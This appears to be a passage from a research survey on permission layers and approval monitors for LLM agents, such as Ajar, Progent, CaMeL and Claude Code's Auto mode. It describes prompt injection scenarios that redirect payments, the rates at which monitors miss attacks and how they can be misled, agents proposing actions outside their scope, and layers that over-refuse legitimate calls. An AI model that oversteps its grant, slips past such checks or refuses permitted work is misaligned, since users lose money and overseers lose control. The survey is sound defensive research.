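Chen and Lin measured how often denylists are incomplete. They collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and considered seven file operations. They used an LLM to propose which of these operations each command on a standard Linux system could perform, then ran the commands in a sandbox to confirm the results. If a list blocked at least one command that could perform an operation, they assumed that its author wanted to block that operation. They called the list incomplete if another command could still perform it.

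Depending on the operation, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were incomplete. To block an operation completely, an author would have to add, on average, 217 commands for reading files, 97 for writing to them, 54 for deleting them, and 3 for changing their access rights.

Chen and Lin regard these results as a lower bound because the LLM probably missed some commands. The number of commands to add is a lower bound, but the share of incomplete lists may not be, because it also depends on the assumption about what each list's author wanted. An author might have blocked a command for only one of the things it does. Still, the counts are high enough that listing every command isn't a practical way to block most of these operations.

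The study offers two explanations. Less popular commands were more likely to be missing from the lists, which suggests that the people who wrote the lists didn't know about them. Commands that perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that perform only one. List writers may leave out these multi-operation commands because the commands have harmless uses.

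Chen and Lin reject a third explanation, that the missing commands have functions their everyday documentation doesn't mention. Among commands whose short help page mentioned an operation, 40.1% got past a list meant to block it, compared with 5.7% of commands whose page didn't mention it. But most commands in the second group probably can't perform the operation at all, so the comparison doesn't show whether such functions are a problem.

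If a command is left off an allowlist by mistake, it is refused, which is the safer error, but a permitted command may still have harmful uses. Operating-system restrictions such as those in *Permission Denied* protect particular files more directly, because they apply whichever command the agent chooses.

### Which methods estimate what the agent could do?

None of these methods estimates the agent's whole reachable action space. Some of them use part of such an estimate:

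| Method | Evidence | What it estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | The request, then tool results | What the task needs |
| PAuth | The signed request | The exact calls the task needs |
| AC4A | The user's choice or an LLM's reading of the request | What the task needs, when an LLM infers the permissions |
| MiniScope | The agent's plan and the service's scopes | What the plan needs, rounded up to whole scopes |
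| NOMOS | A written policy | Neither; it applies the company's rules |
| CaMeL | The origin of each argument, and a policy | Neither; it restricts where data can go |
| Adam and colleagues' system | Tool code | What each tool could do |
| SkillScope | Instructions, code and test runs | What a skill could do, then what sample tasks need |
| Denylist | The author's knowledge of commands | Which commands could do harm, usually incompletely |

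MiniScope uses a list of the calls each scope would allow, a coarse outer bound, only to compare the scopes. NOMOS uses a record of observed calls only to find rules that block legitimate work. None of the methods bases a permission on an upper limit on the failure rate, such as the 0.99% after 300 clean runs.

The difference matters for tools with undeclared effects, such as the file reader that also uploads every file. Progent would allow the call because the task needs the notice, and PAuth would too if the file name matched the request. Adam and colleagues' analysis would detect the upload, but it couldn't show whether this user wanted the agent to read this file.

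## How much unneeded access do permission layers leave open?

Attack success and task completion are the usual measures of a permission layer. Both miss access that the layer would have allowed but the agent never tried to use, because the layer only checks calls that the agent proposes.

Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% without reducing the agent's usefulness, and concluded that Progent enforces least privilege. Progent did stop nearly all of the harmful calls these attacks produced, but the result doesn't show whether it would stop other harmful calls.

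This gap grows as models improve. If an agent ignores every planted instruction, the attack success rate is zero with any layer or none. Sharma and colleagues couldn't use attack success to compare layers because AgentDojo's standard attack failed against their agent even without a defence.

The same thing can happen without an attacker. Some coding agents have an automatic approval mode, in which a separate model (the permission checker) approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three such agents on the same 128 tasks, with requests that stated what the agent could change. No agent proposed an action outside that scope, so these runs couldn't show whether the checkers would approve one. The team also gave the checkers 143 out-of-scope actions from earlier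 runs with vaguer requests, this time together with the explicit rules. The checkers still approved between 8% and 26% of them.

### How Ajar builds its tests

Ajar, released by Sharma and colleagues in September 2026, applies this idea to permission layers in general. It replays an AgentDojo task's reference solution instead of running an agent, and pauses at the start and after each step. In the rent task, it pauses before the first step, after the step that reads the notice, and after the step that lists the standing orders. At each pause, Ajar gives the layer possible next calls and records which ones the layer would allow.

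Most of these calls are unneeded. Some use a tool the task doesn't need, such as the balance check. Others change an argument in a needed call, for instance by substituting another file from the environment, setting a number to an extreme value, using the wrong data type or leaving the argument out. Ajar also includes the calls that AgentDojo's attacks try to trigger, such as the redirect of standing order 6.

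To check that the layer doesn't obstruct the task, Ajar presents each required call, meaning each call in the reference solution, at the point where the solution makes it. It also tests permitted calls, which include reads the agent may reasonably make and steps taken in a different order, such as listing the standing orders before reading the notice. Ajar finds these other orders by working out which calls use the results of earlier ones, then running each possible order in the simulated environment and keeping those that produce no errors.

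The rule that generates a call also determines its label, and AgentDojo's own success checks can confirm some of the labels. Each unneeded call then gets a weight for the harm it could do:

| Effect of the call | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Reversible and limited to the user, such as a read or a draft | 1 |
| Reversible, but involves a third party | 3 |
| Irreversible, but limited to the user | 9 |
| Irreversible, and involves a third party or money | 27 |

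Checking the balance has a weight of 1, and paying the attacker has a weight of 27. A faulty change to a standing order has a weight of only 3 in the paper's examples. Somebody can change the order back, but the bank may have made a payment by then.

### Leakage and sufficiency

Leakage is the share of the unneeded calls that the layer allows, counted by weight. If *C*⁻ is the set of unneeded calls and *w*(*c*) is the weight of call *c*, then

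leakage = Σ *w*(*c*) over the allowed calls in *C*⁻ / Σ *w*(*c*) over all calls in *C*⁻.

Suppose there are only two unneeded calls, a read with weight 1 and a transfer with weight 27. A layer that allows the read and denies the transfer has a leakage of 1/28, or about 0.04. A layer that allows the transfer and denies the read has a leakage of 27/28, or about 0.96. Without the weights, both layers would have a leakage of 0.5.

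A layer can get zero leakage by denying everything, so Ajar also reports sufficiency, the share of required calls that the layer allows, averaged over the tasks. A layer that allows two of the three calls in the rent task scores 2/3 on that task, even if the blocked call is the update and the rent stays unchanged. Sharma and colleagues therefore also count the tasks on which a layer allows every required call.

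A leakage of 0.10 means 10% of the weight of the calls that Ajar generated, not of everything the agent could do, so adding thousands of absurd calls that any layer would refuse would lower every score. The scores are easiest to interpret when compared with those of simple reference rules on the same calls.

### Five layers on 97 tasks

Ajar generated 3,551 distinct calls from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Many of these calls appear at several points in a task, which gives 10,471 tests. Of these, 9,039 test unneeded calls, 339 test required calls and 1,093 test permitted calls. The sufficiency results cover only 92 tasks, because AgentDojo's success check for the other five passes before the agent has done anything.

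Sharma and colleagues tested Progent, CaMeL, AC4A, Permission Assistant, and Auto mode, the automatic approval mode of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Permission Assistant is a research system that predicts which data a user would agree to share, rather than which data a task needs. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), it correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people, using each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. Sharma and colleagues' main test used AgentDojo, whose tasks have no real users, so Permission Assistant had no such history there.

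All five layers rely on an LLM, either to write the policy or to judge each call. With Claude Sonnet 5 in that role, the results were:

| Layer | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks with every required call allowed | Tasks completed without and with the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 0.96 | 82 of 92 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 0.70 | 37 of 92 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
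| Progent | 0.103 | 0.90 | 70 of 92 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 0.72 | 47 of 92 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Auto mode | 0.301 | not measured | not measured | 92.4%, 89.0% |
| List of tool names | 0.355 | 1.00 | 92 of 92 | not run |
| Exact list of arguments | 0.002 | 0.91 | 71 of 92 | not run |

The last two rows are reference rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote from the benchmark's solutions, which a deployed layer wouldn't have. The list of tool names allows the tools a task needs, with any arguments. Its leakage of 0.355 means about 65% of the total weight belongs to calls to tools the task doesn't use. Removing the remaining leakage requires checking arguments.

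The exact list also restricts the arguments and leaks almost nothing. The four research systems leak at least 40 times as much, so most of their leakage isn't needed to let the tasks through. But the exact list blocked at least one required call on 21 of the 92 tasks.

Leakage is a poor guide to how much a layer interferes with the agent's work. Progent and AC4A differ by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. CaMeL's leakage is low partly because it refuses legitimate work. It refused 41.5% of the required and permitted calls, while Permission Assistant refused 8.8%. The agent attempted the tasks once with each layer and once without a layer, so differences of a few percentage points in completion may be due to chance. CaMeL and Auto mode also ran with a newer agent model than the other layers.

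When Sharma and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5, sufficiency fell for all four research systems. Leakage rose to between 0.10 and 0.13 for three of them. It fell to 0.090 for AC4A because AC4A was refusing more of everything, and its task completion dropped to 39.2%. Similarly, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that models tested on AuthBench withheld access that the task needed while granting access that it didn't.

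Ajar also counts the attacks for which a layer allows every call the attacker needs. The count was 16 of 609 attacks for CaMeL, 25 for Permission Assistant, 34 for Progent and 46 for AC4A, compared with 99 for the list of tool names. Progent's 34 is 5.6% of the attacks, well above the 1.0% attack success rate in its own evaluation. One reason for a gap is that Ajar counts an attack even if the agent would have ignored it, though the two tests also used different models.

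Progent's leakage score also depends on how one counts. The figure of 0.103 counts each distinct call once, at the earliest point where Ajar presents it. Counting every test at every point gives 0.034, because that gives more weight to calls that Ajar presents again later, when Progent's policy has usually tightened and ruled many of them out. When Sharma and colleagues switched off the policy updates and again counted each call once, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161, with almost no change in sufficiency. The updates therefore remove access that the tasks don't need, but they also cause some inconsistency. For 16 legitimate calls, including an update to a standing order, Progent allowed the call in one valid sequence of steps and refused it in another.

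### Verdicts on the rent update

For the rent task, Sharma and colleagues report each layer's verdict on four versions of the final call. All four change standing order 7, and only the amount differs. With Sonnet 5, the verdicts were:

| Layer | 1,200 (correct) | 12,000, sent as text | 0 | 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| AC4A | allow | allow | allow | allow |
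| CaMeL | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| Permission Assistant | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| Auto mode | allow | not tested | deny | deny |

AC4A can't express a limit on an amount, so it must either allow all four calls or deny all four. With Haiku 4.5, it denied them. CaMeL blocked even the correct update, presumably because the amount comes from a notice that an attacker could have written.

Permission Assistant got all four right, but it receives only the user's request and the proposed call, so it couldn't check the amount against the actual new rent of 1,200. It probably relied on 0 and 0.01 being implausible rents, and on 12,000 having the wrong size or data type. Auto mode doesn't receive tool results either. A planted rent of 1,300 would be a much harder test for both.

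### Why Auto mode allows more

Auto mode matters more than the research systems because so many people use it. Anthropic made it the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). By 12 November, interactive sessions started in Auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Auto mode's high leakage is partly due to its purpose. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the goal as catching dangerous actions the user didn't intend and letting the rest run without interruption. By that standard, allowing an unneeded but harmless read isn't an error. Ajar's figures are consistent with this goal. Auto mode allowed 54% of the unneeded calls when every call counted equally, but only 30% when calls were weighted by harm, so it was stricter with the harmful ones. Still, it allowed everything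 the attacker needed in 74 of 581 attacks, so its leakage wasn't limited to harmless reads.

But Auto mode rarely blocks calls it should allow. It refused at most 2.5% of the required and permitted calls on which Ajar could score it, and Anthropic reports that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff. Its leakage could also be different on coding tasks, which its default rules are designed for, than on AgentDojo's banking, travel and office tasks. Without Auto mode, many users wouldn't review actions carefully. Anthropic found that users refuse only 3% of Claude Code's requests for permission for a single action.

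### Rules that the layer never received

The three coding agents that Yang and colleagues tested were Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. With the original requests, their checkers approved far more out-of-scope actions than Ajar's leakage scores would suggest, although these were all actions that the agents had proposed themselves:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorized actions blocked |
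| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorized ones. But they had little information to judge by, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool result. In one task, for example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The benchmark's answer allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this limit.

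Stronger models and more context didn't reliably help. Stating the rules cut the approval rate to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and cut the share of authorized actions blocked to 2% or 3%. Some of the remaining errors didn't come from missing information. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Like Auto mode, it lets some actions through because they look fairly harmless.

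Ajar takes its labels from the reference solution, which the layers never receive, so some leakage may come from an incomplete request instead of a badly designed layer. The unneeded access is open in either case, but if the request is incomplete, a better layer won't help much until somebody supplies the missing rule.

### A coarser measure

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured unneeded access at a fictional company with six departments. An agent can hold up to 15 permissions, such as reading the database or sending email outside the company. Each permission has a weight of 1, 2 or 3, and the weights add up to 31. Noyan compared granting all 15 permissions with two narrower policies on 100 test tasks. Limiting each agent to the permissions its department uses removed 27.9% of the weight. Adding a small language model to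 predict which permissions a task needs from its description removed 84.4%.

Those percentages include needed permissions that the system removed by mistake, which happened in 23% of tasks. No version of the predictor met both of the targets Noyan had set in advance, which were to remove needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and to reach a precision of at least 0.90.

Noyan also reports that the predictor granted an average of 0.53 points of unneeded weight per task. About 26 of the 31 points are unneeded on a typical task, so leakage as Ajar defines it would be roughly 0.02, compared with about two thirds for the department limits alone. This is much lower than for the layers on AgentDojo, but Noyan's measure would miss leakage through arguments, because Noyan's permissions have none. Permission to read the database, for example, covers every record in it. On AgentDojo, a list that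 named exactly the right tools for every task still leaked 0.355 through their arguments.

### How firm are Ajar's scores?

AgentDojo's checks confirm only 2,822 of the 10,471 labels (27%). They can confirm that a call achieves an attacker's goal or that a change belongs to a working solution, but they can't confirm anything about reads, because reads don't change the final state. The other labels depend on Sharma and colleagues' rules, which count a call as unneeded if it reaches the user's goal with a tool that the reference solution doesn't use.

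*Aletheia* (2026) tests more directly whether an agent needs a permission. It runs a coding task once with all the requested permissions and once with one removed, and applies the same functional tests to both results. If the restricted run also passes, the agent could do without that permission. Testing thousands of separate calls this way would take a lot of compute. The method also shares SkillScope's weakness of removing only one thing at a time.

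The ranking of the four research systems is uncertain. The 95% intervals for their leakage, with Sonnet 5, are:

| Layer | Leakage | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 0.062–0.104 |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 0.048–0.138 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 0.069–0.140 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 0.071–0.156 |
| Auto mode | 0.301 | 0.261–0.344 |

The intervals are wide despite the 10,471 tests because Sharma and colleagues resampled whole tasks. The tests within a task often depend on a single policy, so one mistake in that policy can affect dozens of them. Two layers with overlapping intervals may still differ in tightness, since all the layers faced the same tasks and a task-by-task comparison might show a difference between some pairs. The intervals also leave out the variation between runs. Given identical input, the layers repeated only 91% to 98% of their verdicts, and AC4A's leakage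 was 0.111, 0.136 and 0.096 in three runs.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If every unneeded call counts equally, Permission Assistant moves from the lowest leakage of the four to the highest (0.207), and CaMeL becomes the lowest (0.110). Permission Assistant evidently allows many harmless reads but stops most of the dangerous calls. Whether that is better than CaMeL's pattern depends on whether one unneeded payment is as bad as 27 unneeded reads, which no benchmark can determine. With a history of earlier decisions, Permission Assistant's weighted leakage fell to 0.022, but Sharma and colleagues built that history from Ajar's own labels for other tasks, so a real user's history would probably help less.

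The gap between Auto mode and the research systems is much larger than the uncertainty from sampling or repeated runs. However, Auto mode could be scored only on the calls that Claude Code's agent issued, about 3,150 of the 3,551. The agent may have been less likely to issue harmful or malformed calls, so the missing calls may differ from the rest. This makes the comparison between Auto mode's 0.301 and the 0.355 for the list of tool names only approximate.

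Finally, Ajar takes argument values from the simulated environment, the reference solution and the benchmark's attacks, but an attacker could use an account number or a message that appears in none of them. Ajar also changes only one argument in each altered call, so it could miss a layer that refuses a wrong recipient or a wrong amount on its own but allows the two together.

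## Which estimate should decide a permission?

None of the layers that Sharma and colleagues tested allowed everything the tasks needed and refused everything else. A deployer therefore has to choose which mistakes to risk, and that choice depends on which estimate of the agent they trust. Some published guidance recommends setting permissions as if the agent will make every call they allow. Developers of coding agents put more weight on how models behave in tests, and use a second model to judge each call. Security agencies mostly sort calls by potential harm and set the strictest limits on irreversible ones.

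### Planning for an attacker who holds the tools

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for worst-case planning in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the text separate from the command. Language models have no equivalent protection, so David C thinks developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

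On this view, the outer bound decides the permission. A low attack success rate doesn't change that, because an attacker chooses the input rather than drawing it from the testers' sample. David C recommends limiting the agent's actions with ordinary code, and refers readers to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues that describes architectures for different situations. He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading email from strangers would then have no tool that a stranger shouldn't use.

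The Willison-Bista rule restricts an agent only because of what it reads. But the agents in AISI's cybersecurity exercise acted against outsiders even though no attacker was involved. Assuming that an agent may make any call it is permitted to make covers that case too, because the assumption doesn't depend on why the agent makes the call.

### Letting a model judge each call

Strict limits can weaken security if people get around them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which by default asks the user before acting outside its sandbox. Some users switch to a mode without limits. Others allow every command that starts with "python", or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission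 checks switched off. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to relying on a model's judgement is running the agent without checks.

Auto-review uses a separate model to approve or refuse Codex's requests to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found another way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unrequested data transfers, and 99.3% of prompt injections of the main kinds. But testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

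Anthropic's strongest-looking result for Auto mode comes from the company Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto mode. If all the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 0.42%. With only 72 different scenarios, the evidence may be closer to 72 independent runs, for which the limit is 4.1%. The attacks were also optimised against an older model. They succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models even without Auto mode, so the test shows little about what Auto mode adds.

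A test by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, is more informative about the check itself. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it. A miss rate of 7% is a large improvement for an agent that occasionally oversteps by mistake. It is much less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the check, ten attempts would succeed at least once 52% of the time. (Auto mode makes this harder by returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row.)

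### Sorting calls by harm

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance published in May by six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The designer or operator, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval.

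The guidance also recommends starting with narrow access and extending it as evaluations support doing so. This gives behavioural evidence a limited role. The outer bound shows which irreversible calls are possible, and those get a firm limit. A good test record can justify looser rules for reversible calls, where a mistake does much less harm. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data.

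A European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, supports the same general approach. The practices that the NCSC draws from it include giving agents the minimum access for the shortest time required, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC issued further interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC asks organisations to assess first how much autonomy a system needs.

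The coding agents are closer to this approach than the arguments for them might suggest. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, Codex keeps the same sandbox, network limits and file limits, and only the reviewer changes. In Auto mode, Claude Code edits files in the project folder without a check, because version control lets the user review the edits afterwards, but most riskier actions go to the classifier. Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The main remaining dispute is over who should approve calls that are both risky and often necessary.

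### The rent task, permission by permission

None of these sources discusses the rent task, but their rules imply roughly the following grants:

| Permission | Plan for the worst case | Let a model judge | Sort by harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the notice | Grant for this file | Grant | Grant |
| List the standing orders | Grant if the agent can't send data out | Grant | Grant |
| Update order 7 | Grant with a fixed recipient and a capped amount | Check each call | Grant within the cap and notify the user |
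| Update any order | Refuse | Check each call | Ask the user each time |
| Send money | Refuse | Check each call | Refuse, since the task doesn't need it |
| Main evidence | Code, schemas and credentials | Tests of the agent and the checker | Code and credentials for irreversible calls, tests for the rest |

Listing the standing orders shows whom the user pays and how much. An agent that can also send money could pass this information to a stranger in the payment's subject field. Under the worst-case approach, whether the agent may list standing orders therefore depends on what else it can do.

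Taken literally, the Willison-Bista rule would stop the rent task. A landlord has no right to change a tenant's standing orders, so the agent would lose that right once it read the landlord's notice. A deployer could instead accept the remaining risk of the narrow tool for order 7, which fixes the recipient and limits the amount to between 1,100 and 1,300. A planted figure could then make the payment wrong by at most 100 a month. The user can decide whether that is tolerable without knowing anything about the model.

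A model that judges calls has a harder job, because the user never mentioned order 7. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar case in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name. Auto mode is designed to block this because the user may have meant another job. In Ajar's test, auto mode allowed the rent update, although the agent had chosen the order in much the same way. Auto mode doesn't receive tool results, so it can't confirm that order 7 pays the rent. A change of recipient would at least be visible in the call.

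Sorting by harm depends on when a change becomes irreversible. The user can correct a standing order at no cost until the bank makes the next payment, so the user must be notified before then. A transfer to a stranger may be unrecoverable as soon as the bank sends it.

For this task, planning for the worst case and sorting by harm give similar answers, because a developer can build a narrow tool in advance. They would differ more for an agent that takes open-ended requests, since nobody can build a separate tool for every possible request.

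### What a person's approval adds

Sorting by harm relies on people to catch the worst calls, and the best available experiment suggests they often don't. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

Auto mode also blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

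The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own bank accounts would probably do better. Fatigue explains only part of the low refusal rate, since testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. After 50 or more earlier requests, they refused about 5%. Reducing the number of requests would help, but on this evidence it wouldn't be enough.

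Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Some of those plan rejections are surely about quality rather than safety. Still, a user who sees "raise the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200, as the landlord's notice says" is more likely to spot an error than one who sees a tool name and some arguments.

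An approval can also cover more than the user intended. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines this problem using AgentDojo tasks. If the system stores an approval for a whole operation, it allows later calls to that operation regardless of their arguments. A user who approved the rent update would also have approved the redirect of order 6. A rule modelled on PAuth, which requires the current task to justify every resource a call affects, blocked the harmful calls in the comparison.

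Models that act as approvers also make mistakes. When Auto mode misses a dangerous action, it has usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, the user may have approved a similar action earlier, or said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. Because people often miss dangerous commands, a limit enforced in code is a safer final safeguard wherever the task allows one.

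### The same call on different paths

So far, each permission has applied to a call and its arguments, but whether a call is authorised can also depend on what led the agent to make it. For example, setting order 7 to 1,200 is authorised if the user asked for it, but not if the instruction came from a stranger's email.

*Same Action, Different Justification*, an ICML 2026 study, tests this with matched pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and arguments, but the action is validly authorised in only one. A defence separates the pair if it allows one action and refuses the other. Keyword filters never separated a pair, because the two actions are identical.

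An LLM judge that received the input and the action could tell the paired runs apart in two of the five families, where the user's intent was visible. It failed completely on the other three. On one of these, which concerned whether a verifiable chain connected the action to the user's instruction, the judge mostly allowed both runs. Three stronger models also failed on that family, which suggests that they lacked the necessary information. A second version of the abstract of *Same Action, Different Justification* is more cautious about another family, pairs with ambiguous intent, and reports that results there varied by model.

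The study's own system, CCA, separated all five families. It receives trusted records of where each instruction came from, what authority each agent passed on, and which steps the audit log covers. The judges didn't have these records, so CCA's perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. A deployed system would also have to produce them reliably. CCA doesn't check the content that moves along a valid path. If the user asks the agent to follow the landlord's notice, CCA wouldn't catch a planted rent of 12,000, because the notice is an authorised source.

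When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, it is easy to lose track of who requested the task. Anthropic points out that the sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks as if the user requested it. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handoff, while it can still compare the task with the user's request, and reviews the sub-agent's actions when the results come back.

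Other benchmarks test single parts of the path. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) keeps the operation fixed and changes the evidence of authorisation, such as who issued a grant or whether somebody has withdrawn it. A reviewer that always approves or always refuses gets half of the cases wrong. *SudoBench* (2026) changes one field at a time in the information about who authorised what, and outlines an extension that keeps the permission the same but moves the clock past the permission's expiry time.

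Ordinary code can check some conditions on the path an agent takes. *It's Not Just What Agents Can Do* (2026) gives the example of an agent that moves records between systems and must confirm that the backup succeeded before it deletes anything. A permission layer can enforce this by allowing deletion only after a successful backup call. To justify such a rule, an estimate has to cover sequences of calls, because a list of reachable calls includes deletion whether or not the backup succeeded.

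### Permissions that combine across agents

Suppose one agent reads the user's letters and writes a summary to a shared file, and another reads that file and updates standing orders. The second agent never opens a letter, so a separate review of each agent might approve both. But an instruction planted in a letter could pass through the summary to the second agent, which controls the payments.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before deployment. The method places an organisation's resources in a tree, with departments as branches, and measures the distance between actions on two different resources as

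*d* = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1).

*D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a factor from 1 to 2 that rises with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's fictional company, two sensitive resources are about 0.055 apart if they are in different parts of the finance department, and about 0.219 apart if one is in finance and the other is in engineering.

The method then draws an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold. The second agent must be able to read something that the first can write, or the two must be able to exchange messages. The permissions involved must also span a minimum distance, which the organisation chooses. An agent's "effective autonomy" consists of its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. This overestimates what an agent can do, since an arrow shows only possible influence.

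In one of Parisel's examples, one agent requests access to a release file and another decides whether to grant it. The requesting agent writes evidence to a queue that the deciding agent reads. Both agents stay within the company's limit of 0.5 on the span of permissions an agent may hold or reach, but the method still flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision on its own request.

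But that result depends on a permission unrelated to the request. The arrow reaches the threshold of 0.219 only because the deciding agent can also read a deployment policy in engineering. Without that permission, the widest span would be 0.055, so the arrow and the warning would disappear even though the requester would still be writing the evidence. Similarly, if the letters and the standing orders both belonged to the finance department, the two payment agents would be at most 0.063 apart and the method would miss them. Lowering the threshold would catch these cases but produce more warnings to review.

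The method also doesn't represent time or the order of actions, and it assigns a distance of zero between reading a resource and deleting it. Parisel illustrates it only on the fictional company, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would be useful in practice. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorising agents, list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems.

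### When to redo the estimate

Different changes invalidate different parts of an estimate:

| Change | What still holds | What to redo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or prompt | The outer bound from code and credentials | Behavioural tests and limits on failure rates |
| New or updated tool | Little, if the tool can run code or reach other tools' credentials | Code analysis, tests and combinations with other tools |
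| New credential | Limits that the tools' code enforces | The outer bound on effects |
| New data source | The outer bound, if it already assumed hostile input | Tests with hostile text from that source, and rules about where arguments may come from |
| New agent with shared files or messages | Each agent's direct permissions | The analysis of combined permissions |

Even a test of an unchanged model can go out of date quickly. Trajectory Labs tested Codex's Auto-review in July 2026, and Anthropic published the results three weeks later. By then, OpenAI had released a new version that might have given different results.

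Small changes can also combine to exceed a grant. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes an agent that first adds a software package and later edits a configuration file. The rules permit each change, but together the changes open a network connection that the original grant didn't cover. The paper proposes suspending the grant when an agent changes in a way not anticipated in the grant, even if its current effects are within the limits.

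A permission can become outdated without any change to the agent, for instance when the user withdraws an approval. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a system checks permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by giving the basis for each authorisation a version number. Withdrawing an approval can advance that number, and the system then refuses any call with the old number.

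Organisations often postpone such reviews. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz (2026) that organisations plan to tighten access once they understand an agent better, "but that day rarely comes." Zorz's article, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, also reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only a quarter chose defining what an agent is permitted to do as one of their two main controls on AI, making it the least chosen option.

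Expiry dates make the review harder to skip. The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete, so an agent loses its access unless somebody decides to renew it.
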